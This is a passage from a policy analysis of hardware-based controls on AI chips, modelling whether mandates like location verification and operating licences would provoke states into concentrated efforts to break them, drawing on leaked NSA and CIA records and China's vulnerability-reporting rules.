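Ansari also does not calculate either side of the comparison for states. Ansari judges chip-by-chip attacks economically implausible but gives no cost per chip, and a laboratory that got quicker with practice could make them economical. Ansari concedes that classified work may be ahead of the published literature.

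### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Ansari's standard for states comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The IAEA keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, monitors some of them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. A country could still physically divert uranium, but it would run a serious risk of being caught. In Ansari's version for AI, a register of chips would replace the accounts, monitoring of electricity use would replace environmental sampling, and limits on chipmaking equipment would replace limits on enrichment technology. If a country that had signed an agreement tampered with its own chips, it would leave traces for inspectors to find.

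Ansari lists several limits to the comparison. Nuclear material is radioactive, so instruments can detect it at a border, but chips give off nothing comparable. Nuclear inspection took decades to build and still has gaps. A stolen model, unlike uranium, can be copied without limit. The IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects.

The need for consent is the most serious of these limits here, because China has not agreed to inspections of chips smuggled into the country. Under an export control, the best available evidence is that a chip is missing from where it should be, which exposes the reseller but not the laboratory that received the chip.

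Ansari's standard for states is meant for a future treaty. Under such a treaty, the price view has a good answer to the concentration view, because a pooled national effort to defeat the controls would be of little use to a state if using the result would expose it to the other parties. Until a treaty exists, the price view depends on controls causing expense and delay for a state that already has the chips.

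### Learning from early breaks

Some supporters of the price view don't merely tolerate an early break of a weak control, but treat it as useful information.

CNAS proposed a staged rollout along these lines in January 2024. Firmware updates would first add a basic operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution on shipments already planned for countries with a high risk of diversion. Designers would then make the chips tamper-evident and work towards tamper-proof hardware in later generations. Commerce would grant export licences based on each chip's security and destination, so officials would rely on the mechanisms in harder settings only after they had held up in easier ones.

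CNAS also wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to hire teams to attack the chips and pay bounties for reported weaknesses. It suggested starting with a public prize for flaws in the security features of chips already on sale. When someone found a flaw, the manufacturer would issue corrected firmware, and the security module would keep the chip from running until its owner installed it. CNAS noted in a later paper that operating licences also force owners to keep their chips up to date. Location verification alone does not, because a chip with old firmware keeps working.

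Let *L* again stand for the part of a strong control's value that a state's early practice destroys. The programme reduces *L* by finding and repairing flaws that the state would otherwise have kept for later. But a state that finds a flaw will not claim the bounty, and a prize hunter is unlikely to find the same flaw if the work took a rare laboratory and 100 people. The programme would therefore mostly remove flaws that an outside researcher could find with modest equipment. It would leave the ones that take a large effort to find, which are the ones the concentration view is about.

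The order of the stages also matters. CNAS would begin with an early operating licence in firmware, which is both burdensome and easy to break, the combination the concentration view warns about most strongly. CNAS would reply that the first licences go on chips Washington had already decided to export, so a break would return the United States to where it would have been without the licence. The Chip Security Act begins with checks that leave the chip running, which gives a state less to practise on, but the United States also learns less about how a licence performs.

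Supporters of the price view disagree about how a control should be used. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as an addition to export controls, which would remain if it failed. CNAS also wants to use controls to justify relaxing other rules. In its example, a buyer in Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates would normally get a licence for chips that verify their location and normally be refused one for chips that don't. If someone then broke the location check, the United States would have approved sales that it would normally have refused without the check. The price view's calculation is safest when officials would have allowed the sale without the control.

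Ansari worries about officials who forget this distinction, because policies that ignore determined attackers may create a false sense of security and delay something better. Ansari wants governments to fund research into mechanisms that do not exist yet, such as on-chip metering and off-switches, rather than require them by law. Software for location verification, by contrast, is close to ready. Ansari's advice on operating licences therefore resembles that of someone who holds the concentration view, but Ansari fears that unenforceable rules will make regulators lose credibility, not that they will provoke anyone.

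Ansari also gives a reason not to wait too long. Governments can require features on AI chips only while a few companies in allied countries make the best ones, a period Ansari estimates will end in roughly 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If development takes as long as CNAS estimated, and getting the mechanisms into enough chips takes about four more years, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The dates are rough, but if they are close to right, a government that delayed its controls for several years to avoid provoking a rival might no longer be able to impose them.

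CNAS offers something of a compromise, which is to build the features into chips early and leave them unused until the government needs them. A state could still buy the chips and practice on the dormant features. But users would face no immediate burden, which would remove much of the pressure for a joint response.

### When one payment buys the break for everyone

The main weakness of the price view is that almost any security measure can be described as changing the price of an attack. Suppose that defeating a new control costs $500 million, and that afterwards every chip of the same design works freely (both assumptions are invented). No smuggler would pay that, and few companies would, because their competitors would benefit too. A state might, and it would have good reason to pay once, through a single programme, and share the result. Because only a pooled effort can pay the new price,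 anyone who says the control has "only changed the price" is conceding that it can provoke a concentrated effort.

The price view can still hold if the new price takes a different form. A class break might be cheap enough for an ordinary state team, so the control would fail against the state without provoking a national effort. Or the attacker might have to pay again for each chip, which would make pooling much less useful. A supporter of the price view therefore has to say something about the size of both the fixed cost and the cost per chip.

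Supply-chain compromise is the hard case for the price view. By Ansari's account, it is the more serious threat from states, and its cost doesn't rise with each chip. A supporter of that view can answer that a state would want a hidden weakness in Nvidia's chips with or without a mandate, since it might give access to AI companies' models and their customers' data. That plausibly explains the motive, but a spy wants to keep such a weakness secret and use it rarely, while reviving smuggled chips means using it on thousands of machines that many people handle. An intelligence service might therefore refuse to share it, and a government that badly wanted the chips might then order a second one built for reviving them.

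Designers are trying to make attackers spend effort on every chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns that a sophisticated attack on a single point could defeat an off-switch built on existing chip security. The alternative design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks for authorisation separately and disables part of the chip without it, so an attacker working on the hardware would have far more to defeat on each chip. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

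When Ansari reviewed the design, nobody had built it or tested it against physical attack, and Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for the defences they would need. Because the blocks share a design, a flaw in its logic would be present in every block on every chip, and a state would have to find it only once.

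## How the two views differ in numbers

A flaw that a state has to find only once is worth more to it than a method it has to pay for on every chip. A small model can show how much more, and where the concentration view and the price view differ. The model is an illustration built for this comparison, and no published author proposes exactly this one. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

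### The model

Suppose a state spends *x* dollars trying to break a chip control, and a successful break would be worth *V* dollars to it. The more it spends, the likelier it is to succeed, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

chance of success = 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)

where e is about 2.718 and *k* measures how hard the control is to break. An outlay equal to *k* buys a 63 per cent chance, twice *k* buys 86 per cent, and three times *k* buys 95 per cent.

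The state pays *x* whether or not it succeeds, so its average net gain is

*V* × (1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)) − *x*

It should keep spending as long as another dollar brings back more than a dollar. The return on one more dollar (the derivative of the first term) is (*V*/*k*) × e^(−*x*/*k*), which starts at *V*/*k* and falls as *x* grows. If *V* is no larger than *k*, even the first dollar returns a dollar at most, and the best outlay is zero. If *V* is larger, the state should stop where the return has fallen to exactly one dollar:

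(*V*/*k*) × e^(−*x*/*k*) = 1

This means that e^(−*x*/*k*) = *k*/*V*. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives the best outlay, *x\**:

*x\** = *k* × ln(*V*/*k*)

The chance of failure is e^(−*x*/*k*), so a state that spends the optimal amount succeeds with probability 1 − *k*/*V*. If the break is worth ten times *k* to a state, that state has a 90 per cent chance of success.

The worth of a break depends on the chips it works on:

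*V* = *N* × (*v* − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of chips the state wants to run, *c* is the cost of applying the break to each chip, and *v* is the gain from one working chip over the state's next best alternative. The cost *c* is close to zero for a class break and large for a per-chip break.

### One company, twenty companies, one state

Let *k* be $100 million and *v* be $20,000, and assume at first that a class break costs nothing to apply. A company with 5,000 diverted chips would gain 5,000 × $20,000, or $100 million. This does not exceed *k*, so the company does not try to break the control. Twenty such companies, each deciding alone, would all leave the control intact.

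A state that considers the users' 100,000 chips together (public estimates of a year's smuggling into China are of the same order) would gain $2 billion if it succeeded. Its best outlay is $100 million × ln 20, or about $300 million, which gives it a 95 per cent chance of success. The concentration view depends on this step, where an attempt that is not worthwhile for any one user becomes worthwhile when a state combines their gains.

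If the break instead costs $19,000 per chip, the gain per chip drops to $1,000 and *V* drops to $100 million, so even the state does not try. The state would need more than 100,000 chips for the attempt to pay off, and if the break cost $20,000 per chip, no number would be enough.

Much smaller costs can stop smaller players. A company with 6,000 chips would gain $120 million from a class break that cost nothing to apply, and would spend about $18 million for a 17 per cent chance of success. If applying the break cost $4,000 a chip, the gain would fall to $96 million and the company would not try. The state would still spend about $277 million and succeed 94 per cent of the time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of how to keep dangerous AI capabilities from untrustworthy actors, similarly concludes that tools that raise the cost of acquiring a capability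 can deter actors for whom the attempt is barely worthwhile. These tools are more likely to delay acquisition than to prevent it permanently, because reproducing a capability gets cheaper every year.

The kind of control also matters because it changes *v*, the value of a break per chip. The $20,000 figure fits an operating licence, whereas breaking plain location verification only hides the chips. If hiding them were worth $500 a chip, a break covering 100,000 chips would be worth $50 million, and the state would not try.

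### When the state would have tried anyway

The price view also holds that a state may already want the same break for other reasons, such as stealing AI models or reading the data of companies that rent Nvidia chips. Let *W* be what the break is worth to the state for those reasons. If *W* is $1 billion, the state spends about $230 million without any mandate and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A mandate that adds $2 billion raises the total value of the break to $3 billion, and the state then spends about $340 million and succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

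The mandate has therefore added about $110 million of effort, compared with $300 million if the state had started from nothing. Whenever *W* is larger than *k*, the addition is

*k* × ln(1 + *V*/*W*)

which shrinks as *W* grows. With *W* at $10 billion, the mandate would add only about $18 million.

This example supports the price view on provocation. But a state that already has a 90 per cent chance of finding a class break will probably defeat the control even if the mandate doesn't change its plans.

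The sum also depends on one break working for both spying and reviving smuggled chips. If none of the earlier work carried over, the mandate would add the full $300 million, and if only some did, it would add an amount between that and the sum's figure.

The model also gives an estimate of the harm to banks and other customers who rely on the same security features. In the example, those features had a 10 per cent chance of holding against this state before the mandate and about 3 per cent after it. The loss would be much larger with better hardware. With *k* at $500 million, a mandate would raise the state's spending from about $350 million to about $900 million and cut the chance that the features hold from 50 to 17 per cent. A mandate would therefore harm these customers least where the features already gave them almost no protection.

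### Which control draws the most effort

A weak control needs little effort to break, and a very strong one isn't worth attacking. The largest outlay lies between them. To find it, hold *V* fixed and vary *k*. The slope of *k* × ln(*V*/*k*) is ln(*V*/*k*) − 1, which is zero when *V*/*k* equals e. The outlay therefore peaks when *k* is *V*/e, and since ln e is 1, the outlay at that point is also *V*/e, or about 37 per cent of what the break is worth. For a break worth $2 billion and no baseline, the figures are:

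| Hardness, *k* | Best outlay | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $8 million | over 99.9% |
| $10 million | $53 million | 99.5% |
| $100 million | $300 million | 95% |
| $736 million | $736 million | 63% |
| $1.5 billion | $432 million | 25% |
| $2 billion | nothing | 0% |

In RAND's categories, a single standard operation is enough to defeat the weakest control, while the $736 million outlay is near the top of the range for a top-priority operation. A concentrated effort therefore belongs in the middle rows of the table.

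The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a well-funded non-state group, such as one running a clandestine $1 billion project to unlock chips in bulk. The harder case is a state that attacks openly. In the model, spending $1 billion on a break makes sense only if the break is worth at least $2.7 billion, or about 136,000 chips at $20,000 each.

The right-hand column matters for policy because the chance of success falls in every row. A harder control may draw more effort, but the state still gets the chips less often. A government that weakened a control to avoid provoking a state would only make the control easier to defeat. The state's effort counts against the control only if it causes some other harm, either by damaging other users of the same hardware or by giving the state practice that later helps it defeat a more important control.

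### Published models

The closest published model comes from Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. Their attacker makes a number of independent attempts, each with the same cost and the same chance of success, *s*, and wins if any attempt succeeds. This leads to the same formula, with

*k* = cost of one attempt ÷ −ln(1 − *s*)

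A $10 million team would thus have about a one in ten chance of breaking a control with a *k* of $100 million. Ebel and Mitra also find that the attacker does not attack once each attempt is unpromising enough, and that his effort never exceeds 37 per cent of what the possible gain would justify. They adapted the model from a book by Danskin, who traced it to work on weapons at RAND around 1951.

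Ebel and Mitra add a defender, who moves first and knows how the attacker will respond. In one of their examples, a single attempt on the undefended system succeeds three times in four, and the gain is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. Their formulas then give this sequence:

- With no extra defence, the attacker spends the equivalent of about 1.9 attempts and succeeds 93 per cent of the time.
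- When the defender has spent about 2.2 units, the attacker's effort peaks at about 3.7 attempts, and he succeeds 63 per cent of the time.
- At about 6.9 units of defence, the attacker gives up.

A defender who stops at two units thus roughly doubles the attacker's effort but still cuts the attacker's chances of success by about a third. Ebel and Mitra also find that the defender's best level of spending can jump as the system's initial weakness changes. If that is true of chips, a government could be right to choose either a modest control or a very strong one, with little reason to build anything in between.

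The exponential curve is a conventional choice. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) uses it to model how an attacker's chances fall as defenders spend more, and places it in a class of functions that security economists commonly consider. The defender's best level of spending can also follow a hump-shaped curve like the attacker's. In a model from *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), the best amount to spend on protection is zero both for information that is already safe and for information so exposed that protecting it would cost too much.

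Recent game-theory models of AI chips mostly address other questions. Ansari describes a RAND model of how a developer might hide a large training run from regulators, for instance by dividing it into 58 smaller runs that each stay below a reporting threshold. That developer evades the rules without breaking any chip. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, uses games to study the geopolitical race to build such AI. Ansari also describes a more relevant model, in which Yoon and colleagues find that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry, while lenient ones let evasion continue. In the terms used here, a rival that builds better chips lowers *v*, and so has less reason to break the controls.

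According to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the debate over these controls mostly lacks game theory and analysis of circumvention. That criticism seems fair for the narrower question of how much a state would spend to break a control.

### Where the model can mislead

Under the formula, enough money can overcome any cause of failure, but RAND's scores for physical attacks do not fit that assumption. If a $10 million operation has a 30 per cent chance of success, *k* is about $28 million and a $1 billion operation should almost certainly succeed, yet RAND gives it at most a 60 per cent chance. The experts may have been thinking of obstacles that no budget removes.

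If there is only a 50 per cent chance that a usable break exists, the best amount for the state with a $2 billion stake to spend falls from $300 million to $230 million, while its chance of success falls from 95 per cent to 45 per cent. The state's spending is therefore a poor guide to whether the control will hold.

Money is also a poor measure of effort when specialists are scarce. Perhaps only a few hundred people in a country can do this work, and a larger budget does not quickly produce more of them. A state could make the control its top priority by moving these specialists from other targets, with little change in its total spending. An outsider watching budgets would misread that steady spending as evidence for the price view.

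States also have motives other than money. A military laboratory might value each of 5,000 chips at $200,000, which would make the break worth $1 billion. It would spend $230 million, while the company with the same 5,000 chips spent nothing. O'Gara and colleagues expect mechanisms built into hardware to be most valuable between adversaries who cannot rely on legal remedies. Market prices are also least informative about *v* in these cases.

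Nobody knows *k*, including the state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that checks built into AI chips will probably have irreparable design flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, perhaps replacing millions of insecure chips. The paper also quotes a hardware security expert who said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a device made to guard secret keys) they had got hold of. Academic researchers rarely have $100 million, so this suggests *k* is low. But *k* in the model refers to making a method work on 100,000 chips, which is harder than breaking one module in a laboratory.

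A state that does not know *k* would probably spend in stages and stop when it succeeded. If staging loses no time, each further dollar has the same chance of producing the break, so a state that finds the first dollar worth spending will carry on until it succeeds, spending *k* on average. In the main example, that is $100 million instead of $300 million, with success certain in the end. The hardest control still worth attacking would then draw the most effort. Delay weakens this result, because *V* shrinks as the chips age while the team works. The hump in the table is therefore less secure than the point at which an attempt stops being worthwhile, which is the same in both versions.

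### What the evidence has to settle

Evidence on *k* and *N* will stay rough, because nobody can measure hardness before someone has tried, and smugglers do not publish their sales. Three other quantities do more to separate the two views:

- *Baseline effort*, which the model derives from *W*. If it is large, and the work carries over to chip controls, a mandate adds little. If it is small, or aimed at breaks that work on only a few chips, most of the effort that follows a mandate is new.
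- *Cost per chip*, or *c*. Near zero, it gives a state every reason to pool its users' demand and pay once.
- *The next best alternative*, which sets *v*. Better Chinese chips, or easier access to rented ones, leave less to gain from a break.

The last two affect the state's decision through the same difference, *v* − *c*. With *k* at $100 million and 100,000 chips, the state stops trying when that difference falls to $1,000 a chip, whether because the break has become expensive or because the alternative has become good. If Congress closes off rented computing abroad while designers make each chip harder to defeat, *v* and *c* both rise, and the first increase may cancel the effect of the second.

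## What states already spend on breaking secure hardware

Most of what the public knows about the effort states already put into breaking secure hardware comes from one leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, gave journalists a large collection of secret files, including part of the US intelligence budget and the programme of a conference for people who break security chips. The files are more than ten years old and describe the United States, but China is the state that matters most for chip controls. Outsiders know about China's effort mainly from its laws and the rules of its vulnerability databases, from which they can learn much more about software than about hardware.

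### The CIA and Apple's chips

From 2006 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sponsored a yearly meeting called the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree. Trusted computing is security that starts from hardware, an idea that attestation on AI chips also relies on. For example, many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that stores encryption keys and guards against unauthorised changes to software. In their invitation to the seventh meeting, in February 2012, the organisers wrote that Trusted Platform Modules "pose both threats and opportunities" and asked for talks that would help developers get round new security features (CIA, *TCB Jamboree 2012*). *TCB Jamboree*, a page on an internal wiki, describes a standing CIA research programme behind the meetings, with its own contractors, and a counterpart at the NSA.

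Apple was a regular subject at the conference. The Intercept (2015), which published its papers, reported that a speaker in March 2010 discussed ways into the iPhone 3G and looked ahead to the unreleased iPad. A year later, two talks covered the A4, the processor in that iPad. Apple had built the same secret key into every A4, so every iPhone 4, iPod touch and iPad with that chip shared it. One team was trying to recover the key without damaging the chip, and another by taking the chip apart.

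The speakers said they wanted the shared key because American intelligence was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, and Apple kept repairing them. If physical work on a few chips yielded the key, analysts could read the phone's encrypted start-up firmware and search it for new flaws that would allow a class break, an attack that works on every A4 device.

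Neither team is known to have recovered the key. The speakers promised to report their progress and described the benefits "if successful", and The Intercept found nothing in the documents about how well the work had gone. In 2012, Sandia National Laboratories, which a contractor ran for the government's nuclear weapons agency, gave a talk on the next processor, the A5. The talk's entry in the programme had no summary, and anyone interested had to contact a CIA official on a secure line.

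The researchers claimed successes elsewhere. Speakers in 2010 said they could extract the keys protecting encrypted disks on Windows computers that used a Trusted Platform Module. Sandia's researchers said they had altered the software developers use to build Apple apps so that the apps would contain a backdoor, though it was unclear how the agencies would get developers to use the altered version. This approach bypassed the protections on Apple's processor, which may have been the harder target.

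The CIA, the NSA, a national laboratory and private contractors were thus already working together on consumer hardware, though no mandate had provoked them. In 2010 the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, formed a joint team to get into iPhones and other handsets. The goal, according to a GCHQ slide from that year, was to be able to "exploit any phone, anywhere, any time".

This supports the price view's claim that states keep such teams at all times. It also fits part of the concentration view, because the agencies picked a product that many of their targets carried and that had the same security on every unit. A mandated control would also be the same on every chip, and it would be similarly widespread if enough Chinese users had the chips.

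### The NSA's budget lines

Three lines of the leaked budget bear on breaking commercial security. The figures are for fiscal years.

| What the money was for | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing the design of commercial products | $298.6 million | $275.4 million | $254.9 million (request) |
| Analysing and defeating commercial security products | $39.4 million | $35.1 million | $34.3 million (request) |
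| Covertly buying software flaws | no figure | no figure | $25.1 million |

The largest budget line paid for getting weaknesses into products before customers bought them. According to the NSA's budget entry, *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), the project worked with American and foreign technology companies, openly or covertly, so that the agency could exploit a product while other users still found it secure. One of its listed aims was to exploit "foreign trusted computing platforms". Attestation is a trusted computing technology, so Nvidia's security features would fit that description for a Chinese agency with similar aims. The 2013 request covered only 141 civilian employees, and about 84 per cent of the money went to contractors.

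The second budget line funds the work closest to what breaking a chip control would require. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) reproduces the entry, which covers hardware reverse-engineering laboratories and partnerships with the national laboratories. The project had 240 civilian staff in 2011 and a little over 200 afterwards. For 2013 it aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products. Even if the whole budget had gone to those 50, each would have received less than $700,000 and about four people, a small fraction of the resources of a standard state operation in RAND's categories.

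The agency surely spent more on some products than on others, and the average leaves out spending on contractors and the CIA's programme. Even so, the figures show an effort spread over many targets, which is quite different from a state making one chip control a top-priority operation.

The third line comes from *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013). The NSA called these purchases of flaws "additional", so it may have bought others under different headings. The same article describes GENIE, a $651.7 million project for breaking into foreign networks and keeping access to them. Counting GENIE as baseline effort would be misleading, because most of the money went to using breaks and managing infected machines.

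The three lines add up to about $314 million for 2013. The state in the model happens to have spent a similar amount, about $300 million, on a single chip control. The NSA's money went toward influence over whole industries, including phone networks and internet encryption, and secure chips were a small part of the work. They did get some attention beyond the Jamboree. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) reported that the agency had targeted the two leading encryption chips.

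### How China collects flaws

China has made pooling software flaws a legal duty. In 2017 its police ministry stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for demonstrating flaws that the manufacturers then repaired. That year, the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said such flaws were "important strategic resources" and should stay in the country. China set up its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, whose entrants attacked Apple, Google and Microsoft products. A 2018 regulation requires entrants in Chinese contests to report the flaws they find to the government first, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

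A broader rule took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a repair exists unless they coordinate with the manufacturer and the ministry. The rule covers suppliers of hardware as well as software, according to the law firm Garrigues' summary, *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists the 48-hour deadline.

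The authorities seem to enforce the rule. After Alibaba engineers reported a serious flaw in Log4j, widely used logging software, to the foundation that maintains it, regulators reportedly penalised the company for breaking the rule. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* recounts that an American government review board drew attention to those press reports.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced where the reports go:

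1. A company enters the flaw in the industry ministry's database.
2. The industry ministry passes it to the police ministry and to CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT makes flaws available to partner organisations through a database of its own.
4. One of those partners is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Another is a contractor for the Chinese army.

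Cary and Del Rosso inferred this route from regulations and membership lists, so their evidence shows who can see the reports but not what the recipients do with them. Microsoft did report that hackers based in China made more use of previously unknown flaws in the year after the rule, and it called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

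The Ministry of State Security also recruits private companies to supply its own database of flaws. Membership grew from 15 companies in 2016 to 151 in 2023. To keep the highest rank, a company must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that, if the ministry enforces its requirements, the members together employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year.

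These 1,190 people outnumber the staff of RAND's top-priority operation, but they work for 151 employers on whatever products their employers choose. The arrangement pools their results but doesn't direct their work, so a state that wanted them all to study one chip would still have to order them to.

Even so, the rule weakens one objection to the concentration view, that companies keep workarounds to themselves. Suppose a Chinese cloud company finds a flaw in Nvidia's firmware that defeats a location check. If regulators treat it as a security flaw in a product the company uses, the company has two days to report it to the government. The state would then learn of the flaw without having funded or requested the work.

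The rule could also complicate CNAS's plan to pay bounties for flaws in AI chips. If the rule applied to Nvidia as a company doing business in China, Nvidia would have to tell the Chinese ministry within 48 hours of a researcher reporting a flaw, before corrected firmware could reach the chips.

Information in this system mostly flows upwards. Cary and Del Rosso mention a foreign company that submitted flaws in its own products but said it received no reports of flaws others found in them. China's public database of flaws in industrial control systems published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. An intelligence service that learns of a break this way might use it for spying and tell nobody, least of all a commercial AI laboratory that wants to run smuggled chips.

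Evidence of Chinese hardware laboratories is much thinner. Cary and Del Rosso found that the China Software Testing Center hosts a "special laboratory" whose web page does not open. The centre belongs to the industry ministry and lists the security ministry among its customers. They think it probably tests civilian hardware and software before the military adopts it. This is weak evidence at best, since the laboratory's work could be entirely defensive. The industry ministry also funded at least 61 research contracts on the security of internet-connected vehicles, and some of the researchers published successful attacks on foreign brands, including Tesla.

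*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the Chinese army can mobilise telecommunications companies, security firms and universities, and that the security ministry often hires contractors for its operations. This doesn't prove that a Chinese team is taking AI chips apart, but such a team could exist without public evidence, since the CIA's Jamboree ran for nine years before the public heard of it.

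### Whether better security raised the price

Both views assume that stronger security makes a break more expensive. Phone security has improved steadily, so the price of phone flaws could test this assumption. But the prices brokers advertise are weak evidence, because they are meant to attract sellers, and nobody audits them or knows how many sales take place at those prices. Data on what buyers spend is firmer but much scarcer.

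Hathaway wrote in the Daily Dot, citing the Washington Post, that some previously unknown flaws sold for as much as six figures in 2013. If the NSA paid between $100,000 and $1 million for each flaw that year, its $25.1 million would have bought between 25 and 251 of them. A company or criminal group could also have afforded a flaw at those prices, so price alone did not restrict the market to states.

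The agencies complained that better security was raising their costs, but it led them to change their methods rather than give up. The NSA justified its work with manufacturers as a way to manage "the increasing cost and technical challenges" of finding and exploiting weaknesses. The A4 researchers gave a similar reason for turning to hardware. Apple kept fixing the flaws they relied on, so they looked for one it could not fix with an update.

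The harder target did not bring the agencies more money either, at least in the budget lines that leaked. Between 2011 and the 2013 request, the budget for influencing designs fell by 15 per cent and the one for analysing security products fell by 13 per cent. The entry for the larger project lists deficit reduction and other priorities as the reasons. The agencies therefore changed what they did with roughly the same money, which fits the price view better than the concentration view. But two years is a short period, and a steady total can hide a shift of specialists to one target.

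Phone exploits are also an imperfect guide to chip controls because a state with smuggled chips in its own data centre can refuse updates. Cary and Del Rosso credit Chris Rohlf with comparing software flaws to raspberries, because both go bad quickly. Spies have to keep buying new flaws because their targets' phones install updates. A state that refused updates would only have to pay once to defeat a plain location check. An operating licence that required current firmware would remove this advantage.

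### What automation changes

People who look for software flaws have traditionally done most of the work by hand. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, told the national security publication Lawfare in 2025 that the field was "highly manual" and that China's larger number of specialists should therefore concern policymakers. According to *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025), her report compared the two countries' supplies of exploits and suggested that the United States must strengthen its own to stay competitive.

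China has been trying to automate the work since 2017 through government-backed contests in which software finds, exploits and repairs flaws. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) pointed out that such tools also help defenders, who could use them to repair flaws as fast as they are found. Chip controls benefit less from fast repairs, because the holder of a diverted chip can refuse to install them.

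As AI systems take over more of the search for flaws, breaking firmware takes fewer people, so there is less need to pool effort. In the model, the company with 5,000 diverted chips did not try to break a control whose hardness, *k*, was $100 million. If automation cuts *k* to $10 million, the company does best by spending about $23 million, and it succeeds 90 per cent of the time without state help. A control that exists only in firmware may therefore fail without drawing a national effort.

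Physical attacks depend less on searching than firmware attacks do. Attackers still have to obtain sample chips, open or measure them with specialised equipment, and learn from the ones they ruin. AI systems may help to interpret the results, but they don't make the equipment more available. Automation therefore weakens the case for pooling a state's laboratories less for controls that keep their secrets in hardware than for firmware. If firmware became easy to break, hardware would also be the stronger part of a control, and the part on which a state would have to spend most.

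### How much would carry over to AI chips

The flaws that states already know about are mostly useless against AI chips, since a flaw in an iPhone does not help break into an Nvidia GPU. The people who find flaws, and their methods, carry over much better. A team that has spent years reading other companies' firmware can start on a new chip soon after receiving one. China has many such people and a law that brings their findings to the government. A mandate for controls in firmware, which include the first generation of location checks, would probably add little to what the state spends on breaking hardware.

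Some of the NSA's largest effort would be hard for China to replicate. The agency could approach American companies as partners, but China has no comparable hold over Nvidia. China would have to plant a weakness covertly or recruit an insider, which would be more expensive and carry a greater risk of discovery.

It is uncertain how much a state would gain by extracting a key from an AI chip. The American A4 teams wanted one key because Apple had put the same key in every chip. If each AI chip has its own signing key, as designers recommend, an attacker who recovers one can impersonate only that chip. But the A4 teams wanted the key mainly to read the firmware, where they hoped to find flaws they could exploit on every device. A Chinese team could do the same by destroying a few GPUs, provided the firmware contained an exploitable flaw.

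Such a team might already exist to steal AI models, but the public evidence does not show one. If it doesn't exist, most of the effort to break a hardened operating licence would be new, and a mandate could well prompt it. The American record suggests that states ordinarily put little effort into breaking any one product, perhaps a few people and less than $1 million. That would be far too little to defeat a control built to withstand laboratory attacks, so a state that badly wanted the chips would have to decide to do much more.

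## Whether earlier technology controls drew a larger state effort

The United States and its allies have twice withheld technology from a rival that then pursued it through a national programme. The Soviet Union stole and smuggled Western technology it was not allowed to buy, and China is trying to build its own versions of restricted chipmaking machines. If controls provoke states, both programmes should have grown after the controls tightened, and by more than other causes can explain.

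### The Soviet collection system

In 1949 Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to agree on goods that their companies should not sell to communist countries. It kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear goods and "dual-use" goods, meaning industrial products with military uses. According to Hanson's *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, the British version of the dual-use list filled 62 closely printed pages in 1985, about 40 of them on electronics, computing and telecommunications.

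The Soviet state was copying and spying well before CoCom existed. Hanson notes that copying and spying predominated under Stalin, apart from a burst of contracts with Western firms around 1930 and American supplies during the war. *The Farewell Dossier*, by the former White House official Weiss, mentions industrial espionage in Germany in the 1920s and later copies of an American bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine. Neither Hanson nor Weiss gives figures for the years around 1949, so their accounts can't show whether the embargo's founding led to a larger effort. The 1970s and 1980s are a better test, because controls changed then and some figures exist.

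Many of the figures come from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated stolen technology. French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, got about 4,000 documents from him and shared them with Washington in 1981. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) drew on them. The CIA directed that study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985). The Reagan administration wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to make the Soviet programme look formidable. Soviet officials also had a reason to exaggerate their successes to their superiors.

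At the centre of the system was the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, which brought together the ministers in charge of weapons production. It worked rather like a purchasing department:

1. Designers in 12 industries listed the Western documents and equipment they wanted.
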